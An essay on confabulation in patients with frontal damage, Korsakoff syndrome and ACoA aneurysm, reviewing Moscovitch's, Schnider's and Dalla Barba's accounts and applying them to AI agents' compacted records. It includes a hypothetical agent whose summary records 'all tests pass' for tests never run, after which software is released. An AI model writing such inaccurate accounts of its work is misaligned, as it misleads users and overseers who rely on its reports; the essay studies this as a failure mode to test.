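# Confabulation after frontal brain damage as a model for invented events in AI agents' records

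## Confabulating patients and agents that write their own history

Confabulation is a false statement or action that rests on a distorted memory, with no intention to deceive and no awareness that it is false. It occurs after several kinds of brain damage, most typically damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes, and it can be so coherent that a listener who does not know the patient notices nothing wrong. AI systems that keep written summaries of their work on long tasks make errors that look much the same, sometimes recording a test, a result or a decision that never took place.

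In his 1995 book chapter *Confabulation*, the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch reproduced a 1987 interview with a 61-year-old patient he called H.W. The man had suffered a haemorrhage at the surface of the brain, and surgeons had placed a clip near the anterior communicating artery (ACoA), a short vessel that supplies the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Tissue across much of both frontal lobes then died from lack of blood. Scans showed that the damage had spared the temporal lobes, whose inner parts the brain needs to form new memories.

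H.W. gave his age as 40, then 42, then 62. He said that he and his wife, Martha, had been married for about four months and had four children, and he laughed, "Not bad for 4 months!" He said the eldest was 32 and the youngest 22, which was close to the truth. He explained that he and Martha had adopted them, two before the wedding and two since, and agreed that this sounded a little strange. When the interviewer told him that his record showed a marriage of over 30 years, he said that this sounded no more reasonable and that he still believed it had been four months. He said his parents had attended the wedding, his father at 95 or 96 and his mother ten years younger. Both had died years earlier, in their seventies. Asked whether he had married before, he said that he had and that the marriage had ended in divorce. When the interviewer remarked that a divorce would be awkward for a Catholic,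 H.W. answered that the first marriage had been invalid.

Moscovitch treats H.W.'s claim to have been married for four months as a primary confabulation, an honest answer to a simple, non-leading question. The adoptions were probably secondary confabulations, which arose when he tried to reconcile the four months with his correct knowledge that he had four adult children. Any explanation of the case therefore has to account for the first error separately from the stories that followed.

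### Lying, delusion and forgetting

Unlike a liar, who knows the truth and wants to hide it, H.W. did not intend to deceive anyone, and Moscovitch accordingly calls confabulation "honest lying". A patient who confabulates is usually only trying to relate his experiences.

Confabulation is less clearly distinct from delusion. StatPearls, a medical reference work, describes confabulations as false memories and delusions as closer to false beliefs, but adds that research has not conclusively separated the two and that they may lie on one spectrum. Moscovitch relies more on how patients behave. Some delusional patients fiercely defend an elaborate system of beliefs, whereas confabulations do not form a system around a single theme. A confabulating patient who hears the truth may cling to the story or drop it to please the examiner, with much the same indifference either way. In Moscovitch's experience,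 though, a patient can be hard to divert when he is trying to carry out a plan that follows from the false memory.

In ordinary forgetting, a person typically says that he does not remember, or gives an answer with little detail. According to Moscovitch, people with severe amnesia distort their memories no more than healthy people do when memory fails them, so long as the damage is confined to the structures that store memories and recover them automatically. Distortion becomes prominent when damage reaches the processes that reconstruct the past from retrieved memories. Confabulating patients invent memories in addition to forgetting, and their most common error is still to give no answer at all.

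Patients rarely confabulate from nothing. H.W. once took Moscovitch for an insurance salesman because they had been discussing a friend of his who was one. Another patient, whose case Moscovitch takes from the psychologist George Talland, noticed a painting of the sea in the examiner's office and began to talk about his life as a sailor. More often, patients mistake something they used to do repeatedly for one particular event. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that most confabulations are plausible memories of this kind, and that bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5% of the total in the studies they review.

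Confabulation is easy to miss when it is plausible. One of their patients, M.G., was waiting for a brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital to accompany a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that M.G. had neurological problems too and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Another patient, asked how her illness began, described a sore throat so bad that she could not go to school and her mother had to call the doctor. Her account sounds ordinary unless the listener knows that she is 67 and has Korsakoff syndrome. Neither patient's wording reveals the error, so a listener has to compare the account with the patient's actual history by asking relatives or reading the file.

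### Korsakoff syndrome and ACoA damage

Korsakoff syndrome is a severe, lasting memory loss that follows a deficiency of thiamine (vitamin B1). It usually begins with an acute illness, Wernicke encephalopathy, which causes confusion, unsteady movement and disturbed eye movements. If doctors miss or undertreat it, chronic amnesia can follow. Most patients have been heavy drinkers, but *A Clinician's View of Wernicke-Korsakoff Syndrome* (Wijnia, 2022) also lists weight-loss surgery, extreme vomiting in pregnancy and anorexia among the causes. Other abilities can survive well. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a secretary who confabulated profusely on admission and stopped within about a month. After three months without alcohol, her IQ was 115, equal to her estimated IQ before the illness, but her memory index was below 50.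 *Social cognition in Korsakoff's syndrome* (Wijnen, Eikelboom and colleagues, 2025) lists confabulation among the syndrome's characteristic features, along with apathy and poor insight into the illness.

The central case in Kopelman's paper is C, a 61-year-old man. A neighbour found him collapsed on the pavement, and he admitted to drinking a bottle of whisky a day. He entered a London hospital in August in the early 2000s, but said it was December 1976 and that he was 42. After about ten weeks on the ward, he said he had been there for two days and that the hospital was on the Essex coast. He said his brother had emigrated and that they had not met for a long time, although his brother visited every week. He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had held 30 years earlier. In much of what he said, C similarly assigned real parts of his life to the wrong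 date.

C confabulated for at least twelve weeks, and Kopelman attributes this to marked shrinkage of C's frontal lobes. Unprompted confabulation usually subsides between nine months and three years after onset, and sometimes much sooner. False answers to questions can last longer, and Kopelman found that they persisted in half of his Korsakoff patients.

The second classic setting, as in H.W.'s case, is a burst aneurysm (a weak, ballooning stretch of artery wall) on the ACoA. The bleeding, or the loss of blood supply that follows, can destroy tissue in the ventromedial and orbitofrontal cortex, the lower middle and lower surface of the frontal lobes. The onset is sudden and unrelated to diet or drink. Patients who confabulate because of acute confusion stop when they regain their bearings, but Moscovitch notes that the symptom is likely to persist after an ACoA aneurysm. Schnider (2013),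 in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, writes that doctors now report the most striking form of confabulation chiefly after ACoA rupture, head injury and brain inflammation, and holds that what matters is the site of the damage, not its cause.

### From Korsakoff's cases to Schnider's four forms

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described the syndrome in 1887, in drinkers with nerve damage in the limbs and characteristic mental symptoms. He called their false recollections pseudo-reminiscences. Psychiatrists began using the word confabulation in the following years, and in 1901 one of them, Karl Bonhoeffer, distinguished two kinds. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023) describes one kind as dream-like and spontaneous, and the other, the "confabulation of embarrassment", as a momentary invention to cover a gap in memory.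 The second name implies that patients confabulate to avoid embarrassment, a theory that still appears in reference works although the evidence for it is patchy.

Later researchers kept the division but changed its basis. In 1972 the psychiatrist Berlyne contrasted fantastic confabulations with momentary ones, which contain real autobiographical material and come in reply to a question. In 1987 Kopelman proposed the terms now most widely used. A provoked confabulation is a false memory given in answer to a question or a memory test, and a spontaneous confabulation is one the patient offers without prompting. These terms classify confabulations by whether they were prompted rather than by their content, so a mundane falsehood counts as spontaneous if nobody asked for it. The classification also covers healthy people, who produce provoked confabulations when their memory of some material is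 weak.

Dalla Barba and La Corte object that a number of confabulations fit neither of the scheme's terms well. According to an article in Psychiatric Times, others regard spontaneous confabulation as a more severe degree of the same disturbance. The Swiss neurologist Armin Schnider divided confabulation further, into four forms. In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues tested these forms in 29 patients with amnesia.

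| Form | Relation to older terms | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Simple provoked confabulation | The patient recalls a word list and adds words that were not on it |
| Momentary confabulation | Confabulation of embarrassment; often also "provoked" | The patient gives a false recollection in reply to a question or in conversation |
| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | A narrower class within "spontaneous" | The patient also acts on the false memory and is disoriented |
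| Fantastic confabulation | Bonhoeffer's and Berlyne's fantastic type | The patient tells an illogical story that conflicts with common notions of reality |

Ten of the 29 patients had the third form, which is Schnider's main addition. Five of them repeatedly tried to leave the unit to go to work, and another set off for the airport to catch a plane. One woman kept preparing for dinner guests. One man thought he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly. Schnider also describes a retired psychiatrist who, after an ACoA rupture, kept walking out of her own therapy sessions because she was convinced that she worked at the clinic and had patients to see. These patients are amnesic and unsure of the date, the place and their situation. The ideas they act on mostly come from real habits.

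Nahum and colleagues also found that a patient's number of intrusions in the word test was unrelated to the other kinds of confabulation and to every cognitive ability they measured. Momentary confabulations were associated with several different weaknesses, among them poor mental flexibility and a tendency to answer questions about things that do not exist. Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation was strongly associated with failure on two tasks that require a person to notice when a memory or an expectation no longer applies. These results suggest that the word "confabulation" covers several disorders, although the sample was small and only one patient had the fantastic form.

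### How an agent comes to depend on its record

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web search, and reading their results. A program runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model writes a call to one of them. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, which the model reads again before writing its next call. An agent repairing software might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and change another line, all without a person stepping in.

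The model has no memory of the job between steps. In the usual design, its weights (the numbers set in training) don't change during the job, so anything it can use from earlier steps has to be in the text it reads now. That text has a maximum length, called the context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Every file the agent opens and every result it receives takes up room. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after 100 steps, and a long job can need many more.

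Compaction is the usual way to keep an agent working when its text approaches the limit. The program asks a model, often the agent's own, to summarise the history: what the user wanted, what the agent has done and decided, and what remains. The program then replaces the older history with the summary, perhaps keeping the last few steps word for word, and the agent resumes from there. On a long enough job this happens repeatedly, and each new summary draws partly on the one before it. Many agents also write notes to a file as they work and read them back later. Summaries, notes, logs and stored memories are all agent records if later steps read them as history.

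An error in the record is therefore different from an error in a report to the user, who can check. Suppose an agent fixes how a program reads dates and writes that it will run the tests next, but its context window fills before it does. The summary then reads, "Date handling fixed, all tests pass." The second half of that line is an unsupported entry, a statement that nothing in the earlier history establishes. Here a plan has turned into a result. In other cases, a guess about the cause of a fault might turn into a finding, or an event might appear with no visible origin. The model that takes the next step reads that the tests pass, finds nothing in its context to contradict this, and releases the software. The complete log may well survive on disk, but it helps only if the agent opens it, and the summary gives the agent no reason to.

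### A likeness that needs testing

Agents that report events which never happened may or may not fail in the way these patients do, but their accounts are certainly similar. H.W. gave his sons' ages almost correctly within a false account of his marriage, and the agent in the example really had corrected the dates. Both accounts mix true and false claims in the same confident tone, and only someone with access to an independent record of what happened can tell them apart.

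Similar outputs are weak evidence of a shared cause. A healthy person with a faint memory can give the same false answer as a patient with frontal damage. Among the Geneva patients, adding a word when recalling a list and setting off for an imaginary job both counted as confabulation by the usual definitions, but the first did not predict the second. If people's false memories do not all share a mechanism, a false entry in an agent's log needs its own explanation.

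The definition of confabulation is also hard to apply to a language model. Calling a statement a confabulation implies that the speaker did not mean to deceive and did not know the statement was false. This is easy to accept in H.W.'s case, given his laughter and his refusal of the correct answer when the interviewer offered it. With a language model, both intent and knowledge are open questions. The term "unsupported entry" leaves them open, since it describes only a mismatch between the record and the history, which anyone with both texts can check.

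Dividing recall into steps makes the comparison testable. In confabulation, a memory is missing or damaged, and a search brings up something else in its place. A quick sense that the result is right lets it through, and a slower check against other knowledge fails to stop it. The person reports it and may then store the report as a further memory. Each step may or may not have a counterpart in an agent, and each needs a different test. If a model writes false entries while the whole history is in its context window, missing information cannot be the whole cause. If the same model rejects a false entry when asked to compare it with the log, it is able to check entries, but the procedure never required it to. H.W., by contrast, rejected the correct length of his marriage even when it was read to him from his own file.

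## Why memory loss alone does not produce confabulation

For most of a century, psychiatrists explained confabulation as a way of filling gaps in memory. Bonhoeffer wrote of "confabulation of embarrassment", making embarrassment the motive. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, point out that the American Psychiatric Association's 1994 diagnostic manual still described confabulations as imaginary events that patients recite to fill gaps. If memory gaps alone cause confabulation, patients with larger gaps should confabulate more, and asking patients about something they can't remember should reliably prompt a confabulation.

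Schnider (2003) notes that people with extremely severe amnesia, whose capacity to store anything new is too small to measure, do not normally confabulate. Dalla Barba and La Corte report the same of patients who have lost the entire hippocampus, the memory-forming structure of the inner temporal lobe, on both sides of the brain. These patients may still know facts about their lives, but they have no experience of remembering any particular episode.

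Confabulation can also appear while memory is still fairly good. Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2020), in *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, describe A.R., a 77-year-old woman with early Alzheimer's disease. When she saw pictures of cities around the world, she described journeys she had never made and gave plausible reasons for having no photographs of them. At her first visit, she recalled a word list and a short story normally, even after a delay. Fourteen months later, she remembered nothing of the story after the delay, but she confabulated less often. She is only one patient, but a gap-filling theory would imply that she should confabulate more as her memory got worse.

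Schnider and colleagues measured storage more directly, in 16 inpatients with severe amnesia. They classed the six who had acted on their false memories as spontaneous confabulators. All 16 did badly when asked to recall a word list, but recall requires a search as well as a stored memory, so the researchers used recognition. Patients saw a series of 120 items and said whether each had appeared before. About 20 other items separated one showing of a repeated item from the next, far too many to hold in short-term memory. The test's three versions used pictures, meaningless designs and invented words. The confabulators did no worse than the other amnesics on any version, and some scored in the normal range. Recognition is easier than recall, and these patients' memories were still impaired, but some had stored recent information well enough to recognise it and yet acted on false beliefs about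 the present.

### Questions that nobody could answer

Dalla Barba tested the gap-filling idea with questions that healthy people can't answer from memory either, such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" and "Who was the President of Mexico in 1975?" According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, confabulating patients generally say they don't know, as anyone else would, whereas patients who needed to cover gaps should invent an answer.

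Later results are consistent with this. A.R. correctly answered "I don't know" to all 30 questions of this type in Dalla Barba's test battery, although she confabulated on five others. A.G., a man in his late fifties with Alzheimer's disease whom Belli and colleagues describe alongside her, also answered "I don't know" to all 30. All 19 Geneva patients who took Dalla Barba's questionnaire confabulated on at least one question, but Nahum and colleagues found too few false answers to the "I don't know" questions to analyse them separately.

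A.G.'s case is also hard to reconcile with the embarrassment theory. He had complained about his poor memory and remained well aware of it, so he had little to hide, but he was still certain that his sister was stealing from his house. Belli and colleagues considered calling such claims delusions but chose confabulation, partly because the claims seemed to have some basis in fact. His sister regularly looked after the house and had probably moved things.

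Schnider and colleagues designed a stricter test. They mixed 15 questions about real people, places and words ("What is a gazelle?") with 15 about things that do not exist, such as Princess Lolita, a place called Premont and a "watercove". Nobody can have a memory of Princess Lolita, so any explanation of who she is fills a gap. The examiner asked people only to answer as well as they could, and did not press them for an answer.

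| Group | People tested | Mean number of fake questions answered, out of 15 | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0–3 |
| Spontaneous confabulators | 5 | 3.2 | 1 | 0–8 |
| Other amnesics | 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 0–6 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (P = 0.50), and the confabulators' higher mean came almost entirely from two people. With only five confabulators, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it does not show that the groups are alike. The more useful result is that two of the five answered none of the fake questions, such as the one about Princess Lolita. But one of these two, a 45-year-old man who had injured his brain in a motorcycle accident, went into a doctor's office and asked to use the telephone to arrange a deer hunt for that afternoon.

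The most severe confabulator in the study, a 58-year-old woman with a burst ACoA aneurysm, also left her gaps unfilled in memory tests. After a delay, she could recall no words from the list she had learned, added none of her own, and was usually astonished to hear that there had been a list. Yet one morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy had not been fed, though her children were all adults. An old, well-established memory of motherhood led her to confabulate, while forgetting the word list did not.

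### Where gap-filling still has a place

*Confabulations (II)*, a review of explanatory models, calls the early gap-filling theories outdated. That seems fair for patients who act on false memories, but too sweeping for what patients say in conversation. Nahum and colleagues gave fake questions to 25 of their patients, and five answered at least one. Patients who answered more fake questions tended to give more false answers on Dalla Barba's questionnaire (r = 0.69), and the correlation held when they counted only the questions about personal experience and orientation. Patients who acted on their false memories did not answer reliably more fake questions than the others. Schnider's group therefore now accepts that gap-filling accounts for some momentary confabulations. The evidence is thin, since only four of the patients who took both tests answered any fake questions.

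Even when patients fill gaps in memory, they may not do so out of embarrassment. Nahum and colleagues mention the psychiatrist Arnold Pick's older suggestion that the brain fills these gaps automatically, much as it fills in the blind spot in vision. Others have proposed that patients embellish an unpleasant situation, and confabulations do often have a pleasant tone. But some are grim, such as the Geneva patient's belief that he had to bury his wife and daughter, which did not make his situation any more pleasant.

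A few patients do answer the unanswerable questions. *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* (Dalla Barba and Decaix, 2009) describes L.M., a patient with Korsakoff syndrome who consistently gave false answers to questions about personal events, such as what L.M. had worn on the first day of summer in 1979. Other confabulating patients answer such questions with "I don't know". Dalla Barba and Decaix present the case as an exception, and they could not trace the habit to a more basic cognitive deficit or to an unusual pattern of brain damage.

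Patient M.L. is more instructive because her examiners varied the difficulty of their questions. *Are brain damaged people who confabulate even trying to remember?* (Jarrett, 2008) summarises the study, by Gian Zannino and colleagues. M.L. was 55 and had had an aneurysm at the front of the brain. The researchers compared her with two patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate, and with five healthy people. When asked about her last journey by ship, M.L. said she had boarded in Lyons, which is far from the sea, and sailed round Great Britain. When asked what Baudelaire's sister did for a living, a deliberately impossible question, she said "tailor". The others said they did not know.

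M.L. filled gaps, but she confabulated just as much when the question was easy, so the size of the gap cannot explain her answers. She also made errors in tasks other than remembering. She added features when copying a simple line drawing, and she gave the origins of words when asked to define them. Zannino and colleagues conclude that she failed earlier, in choosing which mental process a task called for, and that she may often not have been trying to remember at all. This may not be true of the man who planned a deer hunt, since he readily left the fake questions unanswered.

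False words in list-learning tests seem to have yet another origin. In the 1996 study, patients who added more false words also recalled more of the correct ones after a delay and were better at producing words on request. Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients searched a weak memory harder and so retrieved more words, both correct and false. One woman added 37 false words, most of them from other tests, some taken days earlier. She knew where she was and never confabulated in conversation. The later Geneva study did not reproduce the link with better recall, so the explanation remains tentative.

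### Memory loss plus frontal damage

Confabulation might require a second impairment in addition to memory loss. Psychiatric Times defines the "dual-lesion" hypothesis as the view that confabulation arises when frontal lobe damage and amnesia due to brain disease occur together. This would explain why patients with damage only to the hippocampus don't fill the gaps in their memory. In the hypothesis's usual psychological version, the frontal damage impairs executive functions, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks, hold back a response and keep track of what they are doing.

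Some group studies support that version. Schnider's 2003 review cites two, one of patients with ACoA aneurysms and one of a mixed group with brain damage, in which patients with worse executive failure confabulated more intensely. He objects that such groups include both mild and severe cases, and that extensive brain damage could cause both problems without one causing the other. It is better to compare confabulating and non-confabulating patients whose amnesia is equally severe. In the 1996 study, these groups did not differ in how well they produced words, produced designs, or named ink colours while ignoring the printed words. In a later follow-up of eight confabulating patients, executive scores also did not reliably track recovery.

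A.R. scored normally on executive tests when she was describing her imaginary travels. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite other such cases and conclude that executive impairment is neither necessary nor sufficient for confabulation.

The Geneva results are less one-sided. Nahum and colleagues used the trail-making test, in which a person first joins numbers in order and then alternates between numbers and letters. The extra time that alternating takes measures mental flexibility, and it explained 70% of the variation in the number of false answers on Dalla Barba's questionnaire. Patients who acted on their false memories were also slower than the others, but their times did not help to identify them once the analysis included delayed recall and a test of whether people give up an expectation that has stopped being true. These patients also had worse delayed recall than the rest, even though everyone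 in the study was amnesic. Memory loss evidently contributes to confabulation, and executive trouble seems to matter more for giving false answers than for acting on false memories.

Frontal damage could still be a cause. Standard executive tests measure only some frontal lobe functions, so a patient could pass them all despite damage to an area they don't test. Researchers have to compare patients' lesions to settle the question.

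### Where the damage lies

Schnider superimposed the lesions of 14 patients who had confused past and present reality for weeks or months. The lesions overlapped most in the rear, inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. He writes that every patient described so far with this disorder and a well-defined lesion had damage there or in a directly connected region. In the studies he had reviewed ten years earlier, the amnesics who did not confabulate had lesions mainly in the inner temporal lobe. Some also had damage to the upper, outer frontal lobe, but none had damage to the inner orbitofrontal cortex.

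Lesion size does not seem to explain the difference, since Asaf Gilboa and colleagues found in 2006 that it did not differ between the groups. The location of the damage also affects how long confabulation lasts. In the patients Schnider's group followed, it ended within weeks if the damage was limited to the front part of the orbitofrontal cortex, but continued for up to a year if the damage included the rear part and the adjoining basal forebrain, a region at the base of the brain. One man with exceptionally extensive orbitofrontal damage was still confabulating after more than five years.

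However, orbitofrontal damage does not always lead to confabulation, so a doctor who sees it on a scan cannot be sure that the patient will confabulate. Nahum and colleagues list four patients with orbitofrontal lesions, one of whom had lesions on both sides, who were amnesic but did not act on false memories. They may have had damage in a slightly different place or recovered before the researchers tested them.

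Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that there is a specific site. They count more than 20 brain regions in which damage has accompanied confabulation. The disagreement is partly about definition, since Schnider's claim concerns patients who act on false memories and are disoriented, whereas Dalla Barba and La Corte count all confabulations, including false answers to questions. But they also maintain that unprompted confabulation can follow damage that spares the orbitofrontal cortex and its connections, which directly contradicts Schnider's claim.

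Dalla Barba and La Corte propose that confabulating patients all have a hippocampus that still works at least in part. They cite a review of 79 cases, none with hippocampal lesions, and another 28 patients whose hippocampi were normal. Schnider replies that hippocampal damage in confabulating patients can be as extensive as it gets, and that it doesn't protect against confabulation. One of his examples is a young lawyer with encephalitis who searched the hospital for her files because she thought she was due in court. Dalla Barba and La Corte answer that her inflammation was severe in the left hippocampus but only mild in the right. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone has confabulated after complete destruction of both hippocampi, which Dalla Barba and La Corte say would refute their model. If they are right, confabulation requires some surviving memory function, which makes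 it even less plausible as a direct product of memory loss.

Some researchers attribute confabulation to faulty connections between brain regions. Brain scans of A.R. and A.G. showed no clear loss of frontal function overall, although A.G. had low activity in one inner frontal area. Belli and colleagues favour the view that Alzheimer's patients confabulate when disease weakens the links between the right frontal lobe and the inner temporal regions that retrieve memories. They also suggest a role for the default mode network, a set of regions that is active at rest and normally becomes less active during a task. If this network stays too active, irrelevant material could mix with the memory a person is trying to retrieve. Two patients cannot confirm this theory, but it explains how confabulation could occur with the frontal cortex largely intact.

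### How Korsakoff syndrome can disturb the frontal lobes

Korsakoff syndrome may fit a frontal theory of confabulation, although its typical damage is deep in the middle of the brain. The damage affects the mammillary bodies, two small structures on the brain's underside, and the dorsomedial nucleus of the thalamus. That nucleus is the main relay through which deeper structures send signals to the front of the frontal lobes. Schnider suggests that its destruction may cause the unprompted confabulation seen in Korsakoff patients, because the orbitofrontal cortex then loses much of its input.

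A 62-year-old woman in the 1996 study shows that damage to the connection between the dorsomedial nucleus and the orbitofrontal cortex can be enough to cause confabulation. She did not have Korsakoff syndrome. A small stroke had destroyed tissue at a bend in the bundle of fibres that links the two regions, and scans showed that the fibres beyond the damage had withered. The stroke had not damaged the orbitofrontal cortex itself. She confabulated abundantly, with and without prompting, and added 65 false words in the list-learning test. Yet she recognised invented words and meaningless designs as well as healthy people do, so her brain could still store new information.

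The evidence from Korsakoff patients is patchier. One of the three in the Geneva study acted on his false memories. He had damage to both mammillary bodies and unusually low activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and neighbouring frontal areas, as the explanation predicts. Scans of the other two showed only general brain shrinkage, and one of them acted on false memories while the other did not. Frontal tissue can also shrink in its own right, as it had in Kopelman's patient C, so a damaged relay probably does not fully explain every case.

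### What this predicts for agents

Compaction can remove part of an agent's history, much as amnesia removes part of a patient's. The clinical evidence suggests that this loss should matter less than whether anything rejects a false entry before it is recorded. An agent that has lost a test result could write "no result on record", just as most patients say they don't know what they did on 13 March 1985. Whether language models can recognise this kind of gap is a separate problem. An agent with its full history in view could still record a planned result as a real one if nothing checked the entry.

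An experiment could separately vary how much of an agent's history is deleted and whether each new entry is checked. Deletion might well have some effect, since the Geneva patients who acted on false memories also had the poorest recall. But if unsupported entries became more common as more history was deleted, and a working check made little difference, the lesson from these patients would not apply to agents.

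## The strategic retrieval account: searching memory and checking the result

Severe amnesia alone usually leaves a person with nothing to say, so a theory of confabulation has to explain where the false memory comes from and why the patient accepts it. Moscovitch, whose patient H.W. believed he had married four months earlier, looks for both answers in retrieval, the process of searching memory and judging what comes back. He set out this strategic retrieval account in 1995 and later developed it with Asaf Gilboa and other colleagues into a series of steps, each of which can fail independently.

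### Two kinds of retrieval

Some memories come to mind almost automatically when a specific cue triggers them. Moscovitch calls this associative retrieval, and it may be enough to answer "Where is Paris?" It is often not enough for "When were you in Paris last?", because memories do not usually include dates. To answer that, a person might think about which job he had then, or who travelled with him, until he finds a cue that brings back the memory. He then has to check whether the answer fits with what else he knows. This is strategic retrieval, which Moscovitch describes as problem-solving applied to memory.

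If confabulation comes from damage to strategic retrieval, it should be most common on questions that require a lot of strategic retrieval, whether they concern the patient's own life or general knowledge. Errors about dates fit this prediction well. One of Moscovitch's patients correctly placed the discovery of America in 1492 and then dated the Declaration of Independence to 1400. On repeated tests, he gave dates from 1940 to 1976 for the start of the Second World War and from 1954 to 1979 for its end. He did place events he had lived through within his own lifetime, so some knowledge still constrained his guesses.

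Patients confabulate less when asked about places. One patient located familiar Toronto landmarks correctly, said he did not know the unfamiliar ones, and confabulated about places that he recognised but knew less well. Questions about skills require hardly any search, and H.W. answered reliably about his own. He correctly insisted that he could change a tyre but could not repair a typewriter or a camera, despite strong suggestions to the contrary. These are informal observations of single patients, but the Toronto answers suggest that a question has to bring something to mind before a patient will confabulate about it.

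### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone asks a retired teacher when she was last in Paris. She first has to work out that the question calls for an event from her own life and its date, not facts about the city. A patient who fails at this step may attempt the wrong task. Gian Zannino's patient M.L., who gave the origins of words when asked to define them, may have failed at this step.

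The teacher then needs cues, and "Paris" alone may match too many memories. *Cognitive Neuropsychology of False Memories* uses the example of "having breakfast with a friend", which fits many occasions. People first form a more exact description of the episode they want, which memory researchers call focusing. The teacher might settle on the trip she took with her sister after retiring. If she found no usable cue, she would probably give no answer. If her description stayed too vague, she might recall details from a different episode, a risk that Schacter and colleagues describe in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory*. A poor search can therefore explain patients' many blank answers and some of their false ones.

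Next, the cue automatically interacts with the stored trace, a step that depends on the inner temporal lobe and connected deep brain structures. Moscovitch argues that damage there makes retrieval more likely to produce a faulty memory, and that these errors do more harm if the later checks fail. This could explain why some patients confabulate only about their own lives while others also confabulate about general knowledge. In the cases he reviews, patients confabulated about general knowledge when their memory for it was impaired.

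The teacher might recall a school trip from 20 years earlier, and it might seem wrong to her before she has reasoned about it. In the model, this reaction comes from the feeling of rightness, an immediate, preconscious sense of whether a retrieved memory is the correct one. Moscovitch's 1995 chapter described only one monitoring stage after retrieval, and the later model divides monitoring into this quick check and a slower, conscious one. When the quick check fails, the school trip feels like the right answer and the teacher has no reason to keep searching her memory.

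The 1995 chapter discussed a related feeling, the sense of knowing an answer without being able to produce it. The psychologist Asher Koriat showed that people base this judgement on how much related information comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. Janet Metcalfe simulated such judgements with a computer model of memory that had a separate monitoring component. When she "damaged" that component, the output resembled the performance of patients with frontal damage. Nobody had yet tried these tests on confabulating patients, so the parallel with confabulation was a guess. But Koriat's result shows how a collection of vivid, wrong details might feel convincing.

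In the slow check, the teacher consciously evaluates the memory by comparing it with what she was looking for and with the rest of her knowledge. If she remembers her husband on the trip but knows he had died by then, she rejects the memory and tries new cues. She keeps searching and checking until she finds an answer or gives up. A patient without this check can give answers that contradict each other, as H.W. did when he said he had been married for four months and had four grown children.

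Finally, the person decides whether to respond. Some earlier researchers blamed confabulation partly on an inability to hold back a reply. That could make a patient blurt out the first thing that comes to mind, but it would not explain why he keeps believing it.

The steps do not always come in this order. A very distinctive cue can bring back the memory at once, and the person then works out when and where it happened. For confabulation, it matters more whether the slow check runs every time or only when something seems doubtful. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (2017) favours the second possibility. It draws on the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's view that people use deliberate control when competing responses make a mistake likely, when they are uncertain, or when a task needs continuous monitoring. On this account, rival memories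 do not compete at an early stage in confabulating patients, so the patients never feel uncertain and do not verify what they remember. The evidence is that patients in the trial improved within about three weeks, too fast for a destroyed ability to have been repaired, and that they expressed little certainty about the few confabulations that remained. Patients may therefore still be able to check their memories even when they do not do so, although the treatment might simply have made them more cautious.

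### Burgess and Shallice's alternative

Burgess and Shallice (1996), in *Confabulation and the control of recollection*, based another influential model on healthy volunteers' detailed accounts of how they recalled recent everyday events. They divided the control of recall into three kinds of process. Descriptor processes specify the memory a person wants. Editing processes compare what is retrieved with that description and with what the person has already recalled. Mediator processes do the deliberate reasoning, such as judging whether an event is plausible. Much of this resembles the strategic retrieval model, which uses different terms and mainly adds the feeling of rightness.

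Both models imply that different kinds of damage should produce different patterns of confabulation. *Content-specific confabulation* (Burgess and McNeil, 1999) describes a patient who confabulated about only one narrow area of his life after an ACoA aneurysm. The confabulation stayed the same for twelve weeks and eventually improved with rehabilitation. The case is hard for any theory of this type to explain because a general failure of checking should have let through false memories on many subjects. Burgess and McNeil argue that it challenges the existing theories, and they build their own explanation on the 1996 account of how people recall their lives. A stable error on one subject suggests that the damaged check mattered only where the search kept returning the same wrong memory.

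### Separating the search from the check

Moscovitch tried to compare personal memory and general knowledge by using a task that required a similar search in both. He gave people 12 cue words, such as "letter" and "lonely", and asked them to describe a particular event from their lives for each one. Another 12 words, such as "assassination" and "battle", were cues for historical events from before they were born. Each answer earned up to three points for detail and for placing the event in time, so the maximum score for each set was 36. The examiner prompted people who gave thin answers.

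| Group | Events | People tested | Score without prompts | Score with prompts | Confabulations (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | Personal | 9 | 19.9 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Other amnesics | Personal | 6 | 24.7 | 31.4 | 1.2 |
| Confabulating patients | Personal | 4 | 12.2 | 22.0 | 9.0 |
| Healthy controls | Historical | 7 | 24.0 | 26.1 | 0.7 |
| Other amnesics | Historical | 3 | 21.6 | 31.2 | 3.6 |
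| Confabulating patients | Historical | 2 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |

The amnesics had memories at least as poor as the confabulators', yet they produced far fewer confabulations. Prompting nearly doubled the confabulators' score for personal events and brought it close to the healthy level, but the score rewarded detail, so the extra material was not necessarily true. Half of the trials in which the confabulators responded contained confabulation. One patient responded to "Queen" with Victoria and, when prompted, explained that there was a holiday in Victoria's name because she had not wanted to go to school one day. Another responded to "assassination" by describing a contest between David and Goliath, involving Jesus, to see whether a person could shoot as straight with a rifle as with a slingshot. In the patient's account, Goliath died in an accident during the match.

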